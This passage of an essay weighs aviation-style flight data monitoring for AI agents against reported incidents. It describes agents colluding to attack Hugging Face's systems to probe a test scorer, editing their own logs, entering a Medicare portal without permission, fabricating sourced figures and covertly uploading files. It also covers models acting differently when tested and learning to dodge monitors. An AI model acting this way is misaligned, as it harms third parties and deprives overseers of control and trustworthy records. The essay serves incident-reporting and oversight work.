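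One explanation is that staff treated each alert as a security fault to repair and did not ask why the agents were behaving that way. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the intrusion mainly as a security issue.

OpenAI could not have made the link from its own records alone. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation.

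### What the transcripts added

Hugging Face's records could show what the intruder did there, but not why. OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning and the messages they exchanged. It let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research study this material on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

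About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They were trying to pass a test in which many tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that looked for the solutions online. METR thought the attack was more about finding out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI confirms that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

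The records also pointed to a cause that OpenAI could act on. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. If the agents had discussed 100 tasks, they would have discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the other 700 (1%). OpenAI now trains its models to say that a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop.

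METR had reasons to be careful with this evidence. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Some of the agents recorded in the transcripts had also tried to change the record of their own actions, and METR found successful changes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different copies of the record, but an investigator would need to know which copy was reliable.

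The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used what it learned from this incident to help its monitors recognise such behaviour. Replays of old flights have the same limitation. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

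METR's figures come closest to a rate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so about 1% to 6% of them used the message board. That estimate applies to one very difficult test, on which OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI says agents' tendency to attack infrastructure on the same test could be more than a hundred times lower with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software.

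Outsiders could check some of this, but only on terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, including the one about the earlier alert. The Decoder reports that, for a fuller investigation, METR wants to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred.

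### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and reached non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. The day counts in the table come from the article's dates and the government's announcement on 24 September.

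| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
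| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI first learned of the incident from its logs, but only because someone went back to read them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company began searching billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expected the review to take months.

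After detection, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell those affected. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. By comparison, European pilots must report a listed occurrence within 72 hours.

The government had not noticed the incident, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it. At the time of the hearing, Australia was still considering whether to require reports of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

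Once Services Australia had the email, it could check OpenAI's account against its own logs, which OpenAI did not control. Its testers confirmed the weakness, and its analysts looked for agent activity that OpenAI had not described. By 18 September, Services Australia had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and it rated the impact as low.

In September, as the review continued, ministers named three other government sites that agents had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that deputy prime minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal". OpenAI later confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it not public, within at least five Australian government websites.

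OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This count doesn't give a rate of incidents, since one organisation may have had many and many of the runs under review were not meant to have internet access. Other developers' figures are hard to compare with it. Anthropic, whose agents have also entered other organisations' systems, told the inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites, but how much that means depends on how thoroughly it has searched.

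The public AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare case with five reports attached. The entry is dated 18 June, but its description draws on what Australian officials said in September, so no one could have learned of the incident from the database in August.

### What outsiders found, and what OpenAI published

Sometimes people with no access to a company's logs can reconstruct an incident. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history, so outsiders could check the evidence without OpenAI's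 permission.

The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered them in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, along with a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

Press reports that reached the Australian government gave the new deadlines as six working days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. If the deadlines run from when staff record an incident, the Medicare case would have become public by 28 August. But victims may not want quick disclosure either. After learning of the new rules, the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the portal without the agency's agreement.

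Users could hardly have reported some of the six incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that could not find earnings figures for a Californian county, so it made some up and presented them as coming from the requested source. Another model uploaded a file to the internet without the user knowing, so that it could cite the file in an answer. OpenAI discovered both incidents on 25 May, 16 weeks before it published them.

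In a third incident, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. Twenty-seven cases would make the fault frequent in 1,000 summaries but very rare in ten million.

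## Which features of flight data monitoring carry over to AI

Some researchers, companies and aviation specialists want AI developers to learn about problems the way airlines do. They disagree about which aviation practices to copy, and their critics doubt that these practices suit AI.

### Who wants a flight recorder for AI

The idea began with robots in 2017, when Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England and Marina Jirotka of Oxford argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" that continuously stores its sensor readings and internal state. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned this into a draft standard for robots that deal with people, reasoning that finding out why a robot caused an accident is "difficult, if not impossible" without such data. Macrae (2021), a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham,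 and the World Economic Forum, in *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022), also looked to aviation for ways to make AI safer.

A crash recorder helps only after something has gone wrong. James Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, comes closer to proposing flight data monitoring in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). He wants an industry body to collect and analyse data from AI systems in ordinary use, because developers' current efforts are "largely reactive, waiting for AI to make a mistake and then acting". He also wants a report button on every AI product, which would give the industry both routine data and reports, as airlines have.

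In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system as a model. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a confidential report within four business days of an incident and preserve the agent's records. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the flight recorder is the harness, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, "which has visibility into everything the agent is doing". SAFE would collect records of incidents and some near misses, so it is closer to accident investigation than to flight data monitoring.

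People who doubt that aviation's methods carry over to AI mostly object that AI is a different kind of technology. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), AI "may gain unforeseen capabilities", unlike aviation software. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI changes quickly and that what to measure is "more contested than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard". Both papers still treat aviation as a source of useful lessons.

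Aviation's rules for certifying software require engineers to trace every piece of code to a requirement and a test. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and the same input can produce different outputs. Zietsman (2026) concludes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that the rules apply only to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its written instructions.

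AI systems may respond differently to identical situations. This is a strong objection to certifying them the way regulators certify aircraft software, but a weaker one to monitoring them. Pilots also vary in this way, and airlines monitor them by comparing what they did with a limit, which doesn't require predicting what they will do.

### Limits and measurements

Aircraft manufacturers test the maximum speed for flying with the flaps extended, and the flight recorder stores the airspeed, which can be compared with that limit. AI systems mostly produce text, and there is no unit for measuring how misleading an answer is.

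But agents also act, and software can record an action as definitely as a flight recorder records a flap position. A company that connects an agent to its systems has to decide what the agent may do there, and those permissions can serve as limits. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all provide ways to control which actions a model may take through its tools.

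An analyst also needs to know which permissions applied at the time. Otherwise a log might contain a £70 refund but not whether anyone had approved it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats recording permissions and recording actions as separate features, so a log may have one without the other. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose storing both. For each action, their recorder keeps what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. In their test on artificial data, searching these fields for rule checks returned only correct results, while only about one in 77 results from an ordinary text search was correct.

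Permissions make poor limits if they are too generous. An agent allowed to read every customer's account, for example, can never exceed that permission by reading too many accounts. A company can set its event limits tighter than the permissions, just as airlines set trigger levels well short of what would damage an aircraft.

Flight data monitoring's limits carry over well to an AI's actions, but for text a company would need people or AI judges to do the measuring, and the limits would be only as good as the judge. Suppose a judge catches 90% of misleading answers but also flags 1% of sound ones, and one answer in 1,000 is misleading. Among 10,000 answers, it would flag nine of the ten misleading ones and about 100 sound ones, so 92% of its flags would be false. Airlines have a milder form of this problem. In Oehling and Barry's study, review pilots rejected 77% of high-severity events.

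### Precursors without a history of accidents

Airlines monitor unstable approaches because investigators have found them in runway accidents for decades. AI has no comparable record, so any list of events to monitor in an AI agent starts with guesses. As of July 2025 there was not even an agreed definition of an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). One of SAFE's reportable incidents is an AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. This seems like a precursor to more serious incidents, but nobody has measured how often they follow.

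The link between precursor events and accidents in aviation is less firmly established than this comparison implies, mainly because accidents are too rare to test it. Many harms from AI agents are small and common, such as a wrong refund or a cancelled order, so a company could find out within months whether the events it monitors predict them.

An AI company can test precursors of everyday harm faster than any airline can. For rare catastrophes, though, it has no accidents to study and, in most cases, no physical model like the ones researchers use to estimate runway overruns.

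### A system that changes every few months

Airlines fly the same aircraft type for decades, so they can compare this June's landings with last June's. A company that rents a model from a developer may not know when the model has changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, notes that developers change their models without notice, so running a task again later is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

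Recording the model's version with every action solves part of the problem, if the developer discloses it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends that companies also repeat their checks when the model, its permissions, its data sources or its tools change. Aviation already has a stricter version of this rule for the tools that engineers use to certify software. Zietsman explains that a changed tool must qualify again, to an extent that depends on what the change affects, and that if only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that this makes no difference.

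High volume also helps. An agent that completes 40,000 tasks a month, with an event in 10 of every 10,000, produces about 40 events a month. One month of data is enough to place the true rate between roughly 7 and 14 per 10,000, so even a model used for only half a year leaves a usable record. The long trend line doesn't carry over, because each new version needs its own baseline. A company that drew one line through several versions could mistake a change of model for an improvement in its own procedures.

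### Asking the agent why

A gatekeeper can telephone a captain and learn that a controller offered a shorter route. An analyst can also ask a model why it opened the wrong account, and it will usually produce a fluent answer. But unless the system stores more than the record of the task, the model that answers has only that record, so its explanation is closer to a colleague's reading of the file than to a memory.

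The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, and METR relied on it to explain the attack on Hugging Face. But *Beyond Training* cites research showing that this reasoning sometimes misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because developers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out seems too cautious for an internal investigation, where a misleading clue can still be worth checking.

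A company can give an AI agent the same task 100 times, change one thing and run it 100 times more, while an airline cannot ask a crew to fly the same approach 100 times in the same weather. This experiment replaces the telephone call to the crew and is probably better for finding causes. Some people are still worth telephoning, including the customer and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions.

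### Users have no union

Pilots are employees, and their union can negotiate who sees a recording and for how long. The people in an AI system's logs are mostly customers, who may have typed in their bank details or described an illness, and nobody negotiates on their behalf. They need privacy, whereas pilots need protection from punishment.

Some of the technical protection carries over. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Whoever holds the keys does much the same job as a gatekeeper. But the protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key to a whole batch could unlock every event in it.

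Removing names from AI records is harder than removing them from flight data. Halo-record, an open-source package described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), stores only summaries of the data an agent handles and uses pattern matching to remove secrets and personal details in common formats. Pattern matching should catch a card number but would probably miss a paragraph about a divorce in a small town, which could also identify the customer.

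A company can avoid much of this by monitoring actions first and reading the conversation only when software flags an event. It still lacks a union agreement like the one that makes pilots accept monitoring. A consumer organisation or a data protection authority could take the union's place, but someone would have to give it that role.

### Developers monitor their own products

An airline that finds a bad habit in its flight recordings can retrain the pilot, but an AI developer that finds one in its logs has found a fault in a product it sells, which gives it a stronger reason to keep quiet. Aviation has also had trouble when manufacturers help check their own products. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes found that some Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had felt undue pressure.

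Critics of SAFE focus on this point. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, recalls reporting himself to NASA after he flew through a corner of a busy airport's controlled airspace without clearance. He trusted NASA because it had no power to punish him and no commercial interest, and prompt reporting gave him limited immunity. No public body plays that role in SAFE, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". The draft recommends independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings, but Axios notes that it offers no legal protection to companies that report. A reader replied to Accascina that lawmakers would be reluctant to grant AI companies immunity, and that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft do without waiting for a report.

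Outsiders sometimes see what AI agents do, as Hugging Face did in its own systems. Otherwise, they must be able to tell whether the developer's log is intact. Halo-record adds to each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the next fingerprint no longer matches. But the log's owner could delete an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To prevent this, an outside party has to store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. Even then, as Bindschaedler and colleagues say of their own design, the method protects what reached the recorder but cannot guarantee that everything did.

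Companies that use a developer's model to serve their own customers are more like airlines, which don't build their own aircraft. They have less reason to hide the model's faults than the developer does, though they are responsible for the instructions and permissions they give it. Airline-style monitoring carries over fairly well to these companies, but monitoring by the developer needs outside inspection, which European airlines also have.

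### When the monitored adapt

Pilots who expect punishment may fly to stay within the limit that triggers a flag. With AI models, the more familiar worry is that they behave differently during a test. Since 2025, several developers and outside testers have reported that recent models often recognise tests, sometimes mention this in their written reasoning, and in some experiments behave better when they recognise one. An agent can also mistake a real system for part of an exercise, and SAFE's draft requires members to report such incidents anyway.

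Monitoring ordinary use leaves a model no separate test to recognise, but it works only as long as the developer keeps the monitoring separate from training. If the developer trains a model to avoid flagged events, the model may stop the behaviour or learn a version that the software doesn't flag, and the event count falls in both cases. Airlines can look for flights that bunch just inside a limit, and a company could likewise look for refunds that bunch just below the amount that needs approval. Developers can also keep some event definitions out of training.

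The problem is worse for AI in two ways. A pilot who avoids a limit changes only their own flights, while a new version of a model changes every agent that runs on it at once. Pilots also can't easily edit the recording, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter theirs, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes keeping a record of critical steps outside the environment that agents can influence. Aviation's experience is a useful warning, but its remedies, such as promising not to punish pilots, have no obvious equivalent for a model.

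### An event set for a customer service agent

An invented broadband company shows how these pieces might work together. Its agent completes 40,000 tasks a month. Without an employee's approval, it may open the account of the customer who contacted it and refund that customer up to £50 in 30 days. The first event resembles an example that the security company Vorlon uses to sell its "AI Agent Flight Recorder", in which a support agent starts reading financial records outside its normal scope (Help Net Security, *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents*, 2026).

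| Event | Limit | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens another customer's account | Any account except the customer's own | One account | Two to ten accounts | More than ten, or any detail reaches the wrong person |
| Refunds too much | £50 per customer in 30 days without approval | Up to £100 | £100 to £500 | Above £500 |
| Keeps trying after a refusal | Three more attempts at a refused action in one task | All attempts use the same method | Tries another method and fails | Any attempt succeeds |

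The company's software already blocks any single refund above £50. The second event adds refunds together because two refunds of £40 would each pass that check.

A reviewer reads each flagged task with the customer's name hidden and decides whether the event is genuine. For example, if a woman calls about her father's bill and his permission is on file, the agent is right to open his account. The reviewer marks the event as invalid but keeps it in the database, as the CAA advises airlines to do. The company can then add an exception for authorised relatives. The next table gives one month's results.

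| Event | Flagged | Genuine | Genuine per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens another customer's account | 120 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Refunds too much | 24 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Keeps trying after a refusal | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 344 | 88 | 22 |

At ten minutes each, the reviews take 57 hours. To estimate what the software missed, reviewers also read 400 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, which takes another 67 hours. If they find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 75 in 10,000 unflagged tasks contain one. That limit is more than three times the rate they found, so the sample is too small to show that the event set catches most problems. Lowering the limit to 22 per 10,000 would take about 1,360 tasks and 227 hours.

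The company can check whether the events matter by looking at later disputes. If customers dispute 1% of ordinary tasks, about one of the 88 tasks with a genuine event should end in a dispute by chance. Fifteen disputes would be good evidence that the events predict disputes. The same comparison, over more months, would show whether high-severity events lead to more disputes than low-severity ones. It would be little help in estimating the risk of a large data breach, because the company may never have had one.

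To find a cause, analysts look for what the events have in common. Suppose 22 of the 30 wrongly opened accounts involve customers who have just moved house. The agent's search tool looks up the address and also returns the previous occupant's account. Engineers copy those 22 tasks into a test system with invented customers and run each 20 times with the current tool and 20 times with a tool that searches by verified phone number. If the agent opens a wrong account in 180 of the 440 runs with the current tool and in nine of the 440 with the phone number tool, the search tool is very probably the main cause.

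The test might still give a misleading result if the agent recognised the invented customers, or if the developer had changed the model since the original tasks. The company therefore also checks live use after replacing the tool. Wrongly opened accounts should fall from 30 a month to about nine, a drop too large to be due to chance.

| Part of the example | Borrowed from aviation | Invented for the agent |
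|---|---|---|
| Limits | Software checks every task against fixed limits | The limits come from permissions that the company granted |
| Severity | Grades depend mainly on how far the agent went beyond the limit | The boundaries between grades, until disputes support them |
| Validation | Reviewers reject false events and keep a record of them | Reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged tasks |
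| Rate | Genuine events per 10,000 | A new baseline after each change of model, instructions or tools |
| Causes | Analysts compare events to find what they share | Engineers repeat the tasks with one thing changed |

An agent that wrongly told a customer that cancelling a contract was free would trigger none of the three events, because it would have opened the right account, refunded nothing and met no refusal. The customer would find out when the bill arrived, so the company would probably learn of the mistake from a complaint.
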